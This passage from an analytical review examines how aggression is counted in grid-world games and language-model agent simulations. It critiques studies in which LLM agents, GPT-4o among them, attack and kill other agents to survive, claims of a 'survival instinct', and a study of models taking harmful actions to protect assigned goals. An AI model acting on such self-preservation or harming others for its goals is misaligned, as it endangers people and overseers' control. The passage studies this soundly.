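The sighted agents made fewer attacks but killed more agents per attack, which Bejjani and colleagues interpret as a sign of specialised predation. Better aim is one plausible explanation, but kills per attack doesn't measure skill alone. One attack can kill several agents, which is how some populations averaged more than one kill per attack. Blind agents also sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an attack in any direction is likely to kill someone. Bejjani and colleagues noticed these clusters when they looked at the runs, and acknowledge that the clusters make the blind agents' high kill rates difficult to explain.

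Crowding could also explain much of the threefold difference in kills per attack between sighted and blind agents. In the largest world, sighted agents occupied about 6 per cent of the squares and blind agents about 2 per cent. If they were spread evenly, a block of nine squares would contain an average of 0.54 sighted agents or 0.20 blind ones. Random attacks would then kill that many agents each, which is not far below the 0.73 and 0.24 that Bejjani and colleagues observed.

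This rough calculation may underestimate the sighted agents' skill. If they use their vision to avoid each other, fewer than 0.54 of them will be within reach on average. Comparing attacks with the number of agents in the block at the time would show how well each type times its attacks.

A further experiment varied how far agents could see and left the attack unchanged. In the world of 512 squares on a side, agents that saw a nine-by-nine patch attacked on 1.5 per cent of steps and made 0.73 kills per attack, while blind agents attacked on 3.2 per cent of steps and made 0.31 kills per attack. Agents that saw only a three-by-three patch behaved much like blind ones. Better sight may have helped agents choose targets, but it also more than doubled the population, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of skill and crowding either.

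Skill can also raise or lower an attack count. Better aim may explain why larger networks fired more in Gathering, but evolved agents that could see their targets made fewer attacks than those that could not. An agent whose attacks usually succeed has more reason to attack, but it also needs fewer attacks for each kill.

### Weaker attacks

An experiment by Bejjani and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether agents attack more when a rival is easier to disable. It varied the damage done by each attack, using sighted agents in the 256-by-256 grid world. In Gathering, researchers varied how long a tagged rival stayed away, but tagging one always took two hits.

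Agents have at most 10 health points and start life with 5. A full-strength attack removes 10 points and kills anyone it hits. At half strength it removes 5, enough to kill a newborn but not a healthy adult. At quarter strength it removes 2.5, so killing a healthy adult takes four hits, or more if the victim has time to heal. There were four runs at each strength.

At half strength, agents attacked considerably less often and made fewer kills per attack. They moved and ate more, and the population grew. Cutting the strength to a quarter made little further difference. Bejjani and colleagues present these results only in plots, so it is hard to say how large the effects were.

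A weaker attack kills fewer of the agents it hits, so the fall in kills per attack is almost inevitable. The fall in the number of attacks is more informative, because agents trying to kill as many adults as before would have needed about twice as many attacks at half strength. Bejjani and colleagues explain that attacking became less useful, so evolution favoured it less and the agents did not become as good at it.

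This result supports the idea that agents attack more when rivals are easy to disable, at least where killing provides food. It is less clear that it would carry over to Gathering, where tagging a rival does not directly provide food and agents learn within their own lifetimes.

Kill counts also leave out more of the harm when attacks are weaker. A full-strength attack kills everyone it hits, but an adult hit at half strength may survive with 5 points fewer and have to use energy to heal. The number of kills could therefore fall faster than the total damage.

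In another experiment, agents attacked less even though attacking was no harder. Bejjani and colleagues gave newborns 1 health point instead of 5 and halved the rate of healing. A full-strength attack already killed in one hit, so the change did not make anyone easier to kill, and the kills per attack stayed about the same. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that young agents had to spend more time finding food to grow.

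## Language-model agents that can attack

The Gathering agents learned to fire because it had led to apples, and the evolved agents killed because their ancestors had fed that way. A language model in a grid world usually hasn't been trained or evolved on the game. It reads a description of the rules and writes an action. If it attacks, the cause must be the description, the situation or its earlier training, which used mostly text written by people.

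Language-model agents also write about what they are doing, so researchers can log the reasons an agent gives for an attack as well as the attack.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and dies when its energy runs out. It gains 50 units by stepping onto an energy source. It can also reproduce, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

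The harshest test had no food. Two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, enough for about 20 steps if they stayed put or ten if they kept moving. They did not know that the grid had no food, and the standard prompt mentioned energy sources on it. In many trials the two searched together until both died.

Masumori and Ikegami recorded the share of trials with an attack and the share in which an agent gave energy away. They ran the test with the standard prompt and again with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game."

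| Model (version) | Attack, standard prompt | Attack, game sentence | Gift, standard prompt | Gift, game sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (April 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
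| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

Most of the problems with zap counts don't arise with these language-model agents. They don't have to aim, and under the rules a single attack kills, so the number of attacks is close to the number of kills.

How much harm an attack does still depends on when it comes. An agent killed on step 2 loses up to 18 steps of life, while one killed on step 18 loses at most two. Both would soon have starved anyway, so the attack rate counts deaths that happened sooner rather than additional deaths.

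Attacks may not always have killed. One agent justified its own attack by writing that the other "has already attacked me", so either it had survived an attack or it was mistaken. Each agent's status report also has a line for listing its attackers, which would be pointless if no victim ever survived.

### What six trials can show

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. Twelve trials could produce the same percentages, but the number of gifts rules this out. Claude Sonnet 4 made an average of 0.333 gifts per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816. If one trial in six had two gifts and the others had none, the mean is 2/6 = 0.333 and the standard deviation is

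√{[(2 − 1/3)² + 5 × (1/3)²] / 5} = 0.816

No set of twelve trials with the same sharing rate gives both figures. The other five non-zero averages and their spreads also fit six trials exactly.

GPT-4o's attack rate of 83.3 per cent represents five trials out of six, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 36 per cent to almost 100. The two Gemini models each attacked in three of six trials, which gives an interval from 12 to 88 per cent. The rates of zero are also uncertain, because a model that attacks in 30 per cent of such situations would show no attacks in six trials about one time in eight.

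Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their table barely supports this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Pro. They also describe the Claude models as consistently sharing, although Claude Sonnet 4 shared in only one of six trials.

The two-agent test also does not show that scarcity caused the attacks. In Gathering, researchers varied the apple supply and kept the other rules the same. The closest comparison for the two-agent test is a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked at times, but the two setups differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of food. A better control would place the same two agents beside a full patch of food.

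### The effect of one sentence

When the prompt included the game sentence, GPT-4o attacked in one trial instead of five. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks under the standard prompt may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. They call the results the first empirical evidence for such instincts in language-model agents.

Chance could account for some of the difference. If the sentence had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Across the three models that attacked, the total fell from 11 of 18 trials to 4 of 18. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 4 per cent of the time.

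That second calculation depends on the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper reports inconsistently. In the table, Flash attacked in half of the trials under the standard prompt and in none with the game sentence, but a passage in the text gives the reverse. If that passage is correct, the totals are 8 and 7, and the general effect almost disappears. The table is probably right, because another passage gives both Gemini models a rate of 50 per cent under the standard prompt.

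Even if the effect is real, GPT-4o may be playing a character under both prompts rather than acting on an instinct. Language models continue a text in keeping with how it began. The standard prompt mentions dying and killing and has the agent describe its "thoughts and feelings", which fits a desperate character who kills to stay alive. The word "game" may instead suggest a player who gets along with the others.

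The sentence may also change what the model takes its task to be. The standard prompt sets no goal, so the model has to guess one, and staying alive is an obvious guess when so many of the rules concern energy and death. In a game, the goal might instead be to explore or play fair. The model might also take the sentence as a sign that someone is testing it, which could make it more careful. Or almost any added sentence might have changed the rate, a possibility that can't be ruled out without a neutral sentence for comparison.

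Varying the consequences of death in the game would help separate these explanations. Researchers could tell players in one prompt that they restart immediately after dying, and in another that they never return. If a drive to survive causes the attacks, the attack rate should depend on these consequences, and the word "game" alone should have little effect.

Another experiment in the same paper also casts doubt on a general survival instinct. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure and warned them that the poison in the way would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of the trials, as a self-protecting agent would. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of its trials without food, obeyed every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave energy away, yet it obeyed in only a third of the trials. Attacking a neighbour and avoiding poison can both keep an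 agent alive, but the models that did one often didn't do the other.

*The Energy Society* (2026) simulates agents that use up a limited supply of energy as they generate text and stop operating when it runs out. The agents did not donate energy in a competitive setting, but in a cooperative one they began donating it to reactivate others, sometimes deactivating themselves in the process.

### Naming the option to kill

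Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as emerging without explicit instructions. The prompt contained no instruction to survive or to fight, but it included the option to "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". This wording describes the action, its effect on the victim and its benefit to the attacker. The form for the agent's reply also has a space for the number of the agent to attack, so the option comes up at every step. An agent can attack without using up its move, whereas a player in Gathering has to stop collecting apples to fire.

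The agents in Gathering had to learn over millions of steps that the beam could bring them more apples. A language model gets the equivalent information before its first move. Its attack rate therefore measures how readily it uses an option that someone has described to it, not whether it would have discovered attacking by itself.

Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and found similar behaviour. This makes it less likely that the word "kill" caused the behaviour. But all three versions name the attack, so the check doesn't show what agents would do if they had to discover that they could attack.

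*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) comes closer to testing this, in an office-like setting with messages and tools. In one condition, a note spells out the harmful action. A second condition removes the note but keeps the facts from which a model could work out the action. In a third, the model also has to open the messages to find those facts. A grid-world version could describe how energy passes between agents and leave the model to work out that it could gain by killing another.

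In that study, some models attempt the harmful action and then refuse. The study classifies such a run by the model's last decision. In the two-agent test, refusing after a successful attack would not undo the harm to the victim.

In other grid worlds for language models, an attack may not kill its target. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, compete for food on a nine-by-nine board, and the damage from an attack depends on the attacker's strength. The prompt lists the available actions but gives no advice on strategy or cooperation. An attack rate from this game would not be comparable with GPT-4o's 83.3 per cent, because the same number of attacks could cause many deaths or none.

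### Reasons as evidence of intent

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a society of hunter-gatherers, mainly using the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini. The simulation has no board, so any agent can act on any other. Eight agents start with 20 health points each and live by gathering plants and hunting. They can also fight, which does damage, or rob each other, which transfers health points to the robber.

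A fight costs the attacker one point. With the study's settings, its chance of success is

0.6 + 0.4 × tanh(difference in physical ability / 5)

kept between 0.1 and 0.9. The agents start with equal ability, so a fight succeeds 60 per cent of the time and then takes six points from the target. Killing an agent with 20 points requires four successful fights, or almost seven attempts on average. A newborn has only three points and would die at the first hit.

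Agents keep a structured memory of every fight, robbery or gift, with fields for whether it succeeded, which type of agent was on the other side, and "very briefly why you did so". The target also has a field for why the other agent acted, so a researcher can compare the attacker's reason with the victim's interpretation.

In one run with scarce food, agent 7 attacked agent 8. Both had instructions to be selfish. Agent 7 reasoned, "Must eliminate agent_8 first — same type, most dangerous." It kept attacking over the following rounds, while agent 8 never hit back and kept trying to arrange joint hunts with others. Agent 4, which had instructions to help those who help in return, had proposed that the other agents get rid of both selfish ones as a threat to the group. Agent 5, which cared only about its family, joined in and landed the blow that killed agent 8.

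A count of fights would record several attacks by agent 7 and at least one by agent 5, but not the agents' reasons. Agent 7 wrote that it wanted to eliminate a rival, agent 8, while agent 4 wrote that it wanted to protect a group. These reasons help us judge whether the attacks were aggression in the psychologists' sense, which requires the goal of harming another. Agent 7's statement is better evidence of intent than a number of zaps, mainly because the agent then acted on it for several rounds.

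The reasons do not show how much life agent 8 lost. Zhou and colleagues write that the founding agents die of old age within about ten steps, and agent 8 died on step 10. If they are right, the final blow shortened its life very little. But they also describe other founders still fighting on step 15, so agent 8 might have had longer to live.

The reasons the agents gave also do not show what caused the attacks, because the agents were acting out assigned characters. The prompt for selfish agents describes them as willing to "lie, steal, manipulate, or fight if necessary", while the prompt for universally moral agents forbids fighting and robbing under any circumstances. Agent 7's reason may just be its role applied to the situation. Zhou and colleagues accept that individual agents' behaviour follows from their instructions, and they look for emergent effects in the whole population.

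Before an agent acts, it also has to review its answer and check that its reasoning is faithful to its character. Only the revised answer is kept, so the logged reason has been edited in a way that favours reasons typical of the role. The review seems to affect behaviour too. When another model, GPT-5, guessed the agents' types from their behaviour, its accuracy was 0.89 with the review and 0.84 without it.

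Agent 4's plan was not scripted in its prompt, as Zhou and colleagues stress, but the memory form already contains fields for planning retaliation after an unfair hunt, including whether to rob or fight and whether to fight the target "to death". A model that fills in this form at every step is frequently shown killing as an option.

A stated reason is easier to test if it refers to a fact that the experimenter can change. Agents 4 and 7 both cited their targets' selfish type, which every agent could see. In another set of runs, Zhou and colleagues hid the types, and selfish families lasted about 30 steps longer before they died out. This is consistent with agents using the types to choose whom to exclude or attack. However, the result measures how long whole families survived in only four runs, so it can't establish why agent 7 made a particular attack.

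Agents can also base their reasons on faulty information, such as the attack that one of Masumori and Ikegami's agents reported having suffered. Guo and colleagues' harvesting game, in which agents give a reason for each move and name the square they are aiming at, provides another possible example. According to a sample prompt for GPT-6 Sol from October 2026, others had already sent an agent back to a starting point three times by step 40. Each hit should take the agent out of play for 12 steps, or 36 in total, but the prompt also lists 15 consecutive steps on which it had just acted, and both can't fit into 40 steps. The counter may include hits on a player that was already out, or it may be wrong. An agent that retaliated after reading this prompt could give an honest reason for its shot that was based on an error.

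A model's choices can be informative even when it gives no reasons for them. *HarvestBench* (2026) has language models drive tractors on a farm, with the goal of harvesting as much corn as possible, and measures whether they will give up some of the harvest to drive around animals instead of running them over. If a model makes the detour when it loses a little corn but not when it loses a lot, the loss at which it switches indicates how much weight it gives to avoiding the harm. The same method would work for attacks on a rival, by varying what the attacker gains and recording when it stops attacking.

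### Violence and deaths in simulated towns

Newer models could also attack each other in larger simulations. *Emergence World* (2026) describes towns of language-model agents that ran for 15 days. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) summarises the results. The Grok 4.1 Fast town was extremely violent and lost all ten agents within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash town was also extremely violent, but all ten agents survived. The GPT-5-mini town had little violence, but all ten of its agents died.

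If the three towns were ranked by violence, the town with no deaths would be near the top and one with no survivors would be at the bottom. In the two-agent test, an attack was supposed to result in a death. In these towns, agents could punch, intimidate, steal and burn buildings without killing anyone, and they could die without being attacked.

Only one town was populated entirely by each model's agents, so its results are weak evidence about the model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulation, ran it many times with Grok agents and got very different results under identical rules. In one of their studies, a single agent committed between 86 and 100 per cent of the crimes, which they attribute to its prompt. A town's crime total may therefore depend more on one agent's character description than on the model.

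### Code that fights and code that divides the map

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to play Gathering instead of choosing each move themselves. Ten agents run the same program, which can read the position of every agent and apple. Apples return after 25 steps, and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. The language model revises its program three times based on how well the program did.

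The model was instructed to maximise reward in both conditions. In one it received only the average reward, and in the other it also received the four group measures from the commons game: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

| Writing model | Feedback | Apples per step (range) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 4.58 (4.48–4.63) | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward and social metrics | 4.59 (4.50–4.65) | 0.97 |
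| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 3.47 (3.39–3.56) | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward and social metrics | 3.53 (1.60–4.58) | 0.84 |

Gallego also examined examples of the code. A program written with reward-only feedback assigns each agent a strip of the map but also has detailed combat rules. An agent fires whenever its shot would complete a tag, chases wounded rivals up to eight squares away, and flees if one more hit would remove it. A program written with feedback that included the social metrics assigns each apple to the nearest agent and never fires.

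Gallego argues that fighting wastes actions, and that the peaceful program does better because its territories shift as the agents move. The averages barely support this, because the two kinds of feedback differed by 0.01 apples per step with Gemini and by less than the variation between runs with Claude.

One possible explanation is that the combat rules seldom came into play. The program makes a first hit only on a rival within two squares, and rivals may rarely get that close when agents keep to separate strips. The code indicates what the program would do in certain situations, but not how often they arise. The published results include neither zap counts nor peace scores, so it isn't clear how often anyone fired.

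Efficiency may also be a poor test, because there was almost no room for improvement. With about 120 apple locations that each take 25 steps to refill, agents can collect at most 4.8 apples per step (120/25). Gemini's programs collected about 95 per cent of that in both conditions. A tagged agent would miss about 11 apples during its time-out, but the other nine agents could pick most of them, so the total would barely fall.

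Equality might reveal such losses if the same agents kept bearing them. Gemini's equality was 0.97 with both kinds of feedback. Claude's was lower with reward-only feedback, but the values from individual runs overlapped between the two kinds, and an uneven division of territory could also lower equality.

The study can't show whether the peace score itself discouraged fighting, because the models saw all four metrics together. Gallego also described peace to them as the "absence of aggressive beaming", and this wording may have influenced how they regarded the beam, as the sentence about a game may have done for GPT-4o. The description differs from the formula, which averages the number of players in play and so is unaffected by any shot that doesn't lead to a tag.

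## Counting aggressive acts in people and animals

Psychologists and biologists were counting aggressive acts long before grid-world games existed. Psychologists have argued about what their counts measure, and biologists have worked out when an animal should gain more than it loses by fighting over food. Both lines of work affect how to interpret a zap count.

### The psychologists' definition

Psychologists define aggression by the goal of an act. The usual definition, from Baron and Richardson's 1994 book on human aggression, is behaviour intended to harm someone who is motivated to avoid it. McCarthy and Elson (2018) also use this definition in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*. Under this definition, a dentist who causes pain by pulling a tooth is not aggressive, because the patient does not want to avoid the treatment.

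Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, add that the attacker must believe the act will do harm. Instrumental aggression counts as aggression because its immediate goal is harm, even if its final goal is something else, such as money in a robbery.

By this reasoning, the Gathering agents' shots could still count as aggression even though their goal is to collect apples. But the agents may not hold the beliefs that the definition requires, because nothing in their training forces them to represent what a rival loses or would rather avoid. A language model that writes that it must eliminate a competitor comes closer to meeting the definition.

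### The noise-blast task

Psychologists can't let people seriously hurt each other in a laboratory, so many use the Competitive Reaction Time Task. A participant plays a reaction game against an opponent, who is fictitious in most versions. Before each round, the participant sets the volume, and often the duration, of a noise blast that the opponent will supposedly hear after losing. The researchers decide in advance who wins each round and what settings the opponent appears to choose. Taylor's original 1967 version used electric shocks.

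Researchers treat louder and longer blasts as more aggressive. Nobody receives the noise, so no one is harmed, and the score can measure only what the participant tried to do.

A session of 25 rounds produces up to 50 settings, which researchers must reduce to a score. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 published ways to do this. Some researchers used only the first round, before any provocation. Others averaged the volume, multiplied it by the duration (or the square root or logarithm of the duration), or counted the settings from 8 to 10 on a ten-point scale. Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, report that Elson later counted 157 scoring methods in 130 publications.

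Elson and colleagues applied the published methods to three of their own experiments. In one, 84 people played either a violent or a non-violent version of a shooting game before the noise task. The table shows how strongly the two groups differed on some of the scores. A difference is usually considered significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Score computed from the same session | p-value |
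|---|---|
| Number of loud settings (8 to 10) | below 0.001 |
| Number of quiet settings (1 to 3) | 0.002 |
| Average volume after a loss | 0.045 |
| Average volume | 0.074 |
| Average duration | 0.334 |
| Volume in the first round | 0.779 |
| Duration in the first round | 0.959 |

Players of the violent game chose both loud and quiet settings more often, so the two largely cancelled out in the average. Depending on the score used, a researcher could have reported that the violent game increased aggression, reduced it or had no effect. In the other two experiments, none of the 13 scores in one and one of the six in the other reached significance.

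Having many scores to choose from also makes false positives more likely. With 13 independent scores and no real effect, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 about half the time (1 − 0.95¹³ = 0.49). The real scores overlap, so the true figure is lower. But chance is a poor explanation for the difference in loud settings, because the p-value for that difference stays below 0.02 even when multiplied by 13. The violent game may have made people's choices more extreme, which an average would hide.

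The choice of score matters less when researchers compare people's personalities than when they test for a small effect of a game in a small sample. Hyatt, Chester and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms*, reanalysed data from 600 people and found that the links between noise settings and personality traits varied only modestly with the scoring method. The links were most consistent for traits with a general connection to laboratory aggression, such as psychopathy.

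### Choosing a zap score

Researchers who count zaps face a similar choice. They can count all zaps, landed zaps or tags, and divide by episodes, steps with both players in play or opportunities to hit someone. In an invented example, two agents each play a 1,000-step episode against a rival that never fires. One hit removes the rival for 25 steps, and the agents fire only when the rival is in play.

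| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Zaps | 40 | 56 |
| Landed zaps | 20 | 8 |
| Steps with both in play | 500 | 800 |
| Zaps per step with both in play | 0.08 | 0.07 |

B looks more aggressive by the raw count, but A does by the beam-use rate. Neither score is wrong, but a researcher who chose one after seeing the results could report whichever ranking supported their argument. Hyatt and colleagues recommend registering the scoring plan in advance. Grid-world researchers could do the same and also publish the full log so that others can compute the remaining scores.

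Scores also depend on the opponent. Elson and colleagues tested how well the opponent's last move predicted each participant's next setting. In their first experiment, it explained 39 per cent of the variation in volume on average. But the opponent's noise grew steadily louder in that experiment, so participants who chose louder settings over time for any other reason would also have seemed to be responding to it. In the shooting-game experiment, where the opponent's settings were random, the opponent's last move explained only 13 per cent. With three predictors and 24 usable rounds per person, chance alone would explain about that much.

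Lobbestael and colleagues suggest scoring provoked and unprovoked behaviour separately. In data from 423 people, the noise settings participants chose before first receiving a blast formed a separate statistical group from those they chose afterwards. A zap log would be easy to split the same way, with one count for the shots an agent fires before it is first hit and another for those it fires afterwards. Two Gathering agents that take turns tagging each other could have identical totals even if one always started the exchange.

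### Does the noise measure aggression?

In *Examining the validity of the modified Taylor competitive reaction time test*, Ferguson and Rueda (2009) tested whether people who set louder blasts are more aggressive outside the task. They gave 103 students a standardised version of the task, an aggression questionnaire, and questions about violent crimes and abuse of partners. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

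| | Noise volume | Noise duration | Aggression questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression questionnaire | 0.15 | 0.13 | – |
| Violent crime | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Physical assault of a partner | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Psychological abuse of a partner | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Ferguson and Rueda set 0.40 as the minimum for a valid measure, and the noise settings fell far short. That standard is demanding, since the questionnaire would also have failed it as a predictor of violence. But the questionnaire did better than the noise task in all three comparisons. The noise settings were highly consistent from round to round, so the task reliably measured something, even if it wasn't a tendency to violence.

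Some evidence supports the Taylor paradigm. *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm* describes two preregistered studies, with 177 and 167 participants. Scores correlated with other laboratory measures of aggression and with traits typical of aggressive people, and they rose after provocation. The evidence for a link with behaviour outside the laboratory was mixed. *Convergent and discriminant validity of the Taylor and Buss measures* (1987), a study of 55 men, compared the shock version with tasks designed to measure helping and competition, and concluded that its results supported the measure.

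A broader defence compares effects found in laboratories with those found in the field, instead of comparing people. *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* reports that these effects correspond considerably across many topics, including aggression. If provocation makes people both set louder blasts and start more fights, the argument goes, the blasts probably measure aggression. Elson and colleagues cite Tedeschi and Quigley's reply that although hot weather makes people drink more outside the laboratory and judge others more harshly inside it, drinking is not a form of harsh judgement.

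The reply also applies to zaps. Even if scarcity makes animals fight and agents zap, the two behaviours may have little else in common.

The defenders' evidence makes it reasonable to use the noise task to study mild, provoked hostility, but gives little support for using it to predict who will be violent. Researchers should therefore check zap counts against a separate measure of what the counts are supposed to represent, such as the target's lost score.

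McCarthy and Elson also object that participants can often respond only with more or less noise. Someone who wants to protest an insult or deter the next blast has to use the same control as someone who wants to hurt. Most of the harvesting games have a similar problem, because the beam is the only action a player can direct at another player. Researchers could add a harmless warning signal and measure how many zaps it replaced.

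### When defending food pays

Biologists studying territorial animals usually ask what an animal gains and loses by fighting, which they can investigate without knowing what it intends. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, Brown (1964) proposed that natural selection favours defending a resource only when it is economically defendable, meaning that the benefit of keeping others out outweighs the time, energy and risk of injury involved.

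This rule suggests that aggression should peak at intermediate levels of competition, where an animal can gain more from fighting than it loses. When food is plentiful, an animal gains nothing by driving others away. When many competitors seek each item of food, intruders arrive faster than an owner can chase them off, and defence uses more energy than the saved food provides.

In *Competitor-to-resource ratio*, Grant, Gaboury and Levitt (2000) varied the number of competitors per unit of resource among Japanese medaka, a small fish. Aggression first rose and then fell as the ratio increased. Weir, Grant and Hutchings (2011) found the same pattern when they pooled studies of competition for mates, where aggression peaked at about two competitors per available mate.

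In Gathering, by contrast, agents fired more as apples became scarcer, with no reported decline. This could mean that the agents differ from animals, that the experiment did not make apples scarce enough to reach the peak, or that the game lacks whatever makes aggression fall in animals.

### Where a hump could appear in Gathering

A rough calculation helps separate these possibilities. In the earlier hypothetical orchard, each of ten apples returns N steps after it is picked, a player needs four steps to pick an apple, and a tag removes the rival for 50 steps. Two players can together pick half an apple per step, while the orchard yields at most 10/N apples per step, so demand divided by maximum supply is N/20. The calculation also assumes that tagging the rival takes ten steps that the shooter could have spent picking apples.

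| Steps for an apple to return | Demand ÷ supply | Apples gained from a tag | Apples missed while aiming | Net gain | Net gain if each tag also costs one apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| 40 | 2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The gain from tagging is largest when demand is twice supply, because one player can then pick exactly as many apples as the orchard produces. When the orchard produces less, a player gains fewer apples by tagging but also loses fewer by aiming. The gain is still five times the loss, so a score-maximising agent should keep firing however scarce apples become.

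Fighting uses an animal's energy and risks injury even when there is little food to win. The last column adds a fixed penalty of this kind, and tagging is no longer worthwhile once demand reaches ten times supply. The Gathering beam has no such penalty, so Brown's rule would predict the lack of a decline in this game. That result doesn't show that the agents follow a different logic from animals.

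To tell a steady rise from a hump, researchers would need to test orchards on both sides of the expected peak. In this example, testing only apple timers between 20 and 40 steps would not be enough, because firing increases in both patterns as demand goes from one to two times supply. A useful test would raise demand to at least 20 times supply, both with the ordinary beam and with one that takes a point from the shooter for each tag. If firing declined only with the second beam, the fixed penalty would explain the hump. If it declined with both, the gains might have become too small for the agents to learn from.

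The animal studies also vary the number of competitors, which was always two in the 2017 Gathering experiment. When n players share a scarce supply equally, removing one for T steps gives the shooter only part of the absent player's share. If aiming takes k steps, tagging pays only when

n − 1 < T / k

If tagging takes ten steps of aiming and removes a rival for 50 steps, an agent gains apples by tagging in groups of up to five, neither gains nor loses with six, and loses apples in larger groups. This could produce a hump without any fixed cost. The twelve agents in the commons game did learn to tag, but a single beam could remove several rivals at once, and each removal gave nearby apples time to regrow.

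Researchers who compare groups of different sizes should report zaps per player as well as total zaps, because one can rise while the other falls, as happened with the evolved agents' kills.

If the hump does appear, a low zap count could come from either end of it. Players in a rich orchard have enough to eat, so they don't fire. Players in a very crowded one may be short of apples and still not fire, because removing one rival out of many would gain them too little.

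## From zaps to harm: comparing the cases

More zapping meant more harm in some of the cases so far, but not in others. The table compares what the researchers counted with the damage, as far as the published results show it.

| Case | What they counted | Unit | What a hit did | Did the count move with harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Leibo and colleagues | Zaps, including misses | Step with both players in play | Two hits removed the target for a set time | With it between policies; unknown between orchards |
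| Commons game, Perolat and colleagues | Players in play (peace metric) | Step | Removed the target for 25 steps | Against it for the group: harvests recovered as tagging increased |
| Berry game, Köster and colleagues | Landed zaps on marked and unmarked agents | Stage of training | Took 35 points | With direct harm, but not with total losses, which included poison |
| Harvest on a network, Gao and Ventresca | Fire actions chosen | Agent and episode | Took 50 points | Independently for the group: some heavy users protected it, others did not |
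| River game, Morri and colleagues | Attempted and landed zaps | Whole of training | Froze the target for five steps | Perhaps with it, but scores varied too much to tell |
| Evolved populations, Bejjani and colleagues | Attacks | Agent and step | Killed everyone in a block of nine squares | Loosely with deaths per agent; against total deaths |
| Two starving language models, Masumori and Ikegami | Trials with an attack | Trial | Killed the target | With earlier deaths, not with additional ones |

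In several rows, the answer depends on whose harm we mean. A tag in the commons game takes apples from its victim even if the group ends up with more. The rest of this section therefore first considers the harm to the player that is hit, then the effects on everyone else.

### Three factors

The earlier formula for a victim's loss in HarvestPatch multiplied five numbers. The last three combine into one, the average loss per landed zap, which works for any game:

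harm from zapping = zaps × hit rate × average loss per landed zap

The average loss is the total score that targets lose because of zaps, divided by the number of landed zaps. This definition makes the equation an accounting identity, so no experiment could refute it. The equation is useful because it separates what a zap count measures from what the count leaves out.

Two pairings in the river game differ almost only in the number of zaps. Against PPO, the switching agent made about twice as many attempts as the cooperative agent and landed about twice as many hits, so their hit rates were almost the same. Similarly, when newborns in the evolved populations started with less health, agents attacked less, but the number of kills per attack stayed about the same.

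None of the cases changes the hit rate alone. When Bejjani and colleagues varied how far agents could see, the attack rate and the kills per attack moved in opposite directions. Blind agents attacked twice as often as agents that saw a nine-by-nine patch, but multiplying the two averages gives about 10 kills per agent per 1,000 steps for the blind agents and 11 for the sighted ones.

Game designers often fix the loss per hit, as with the 35 points in the berry game. Leibo and colleagues varied it in Gathering by changing the apple supply and the time-out, but they trained new agents for each setting, so the firing changed too. To vary only the loss, a researcher could train one policy, stop its learning, and run it with time-outs of 25 and 100 steps. Even a fixed policy would face different situations in the two games, so the researcher would still need to check that the zaps and the hit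 rate had stayed the same.

### Harm compared with what?

To measure the loss from a hit, we have to compare what happened with something that did not happen. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson make this comparison with a default action, which the researcher chooses. If an act led to outcome y, its harm is

harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here U is how good an outcome is for the affected player, y\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P(y\*) is the probability of that outcome given everything that actually happened. The sum is over all such outcomes. The formula for benefit is the same, but with the subtraction reversed.

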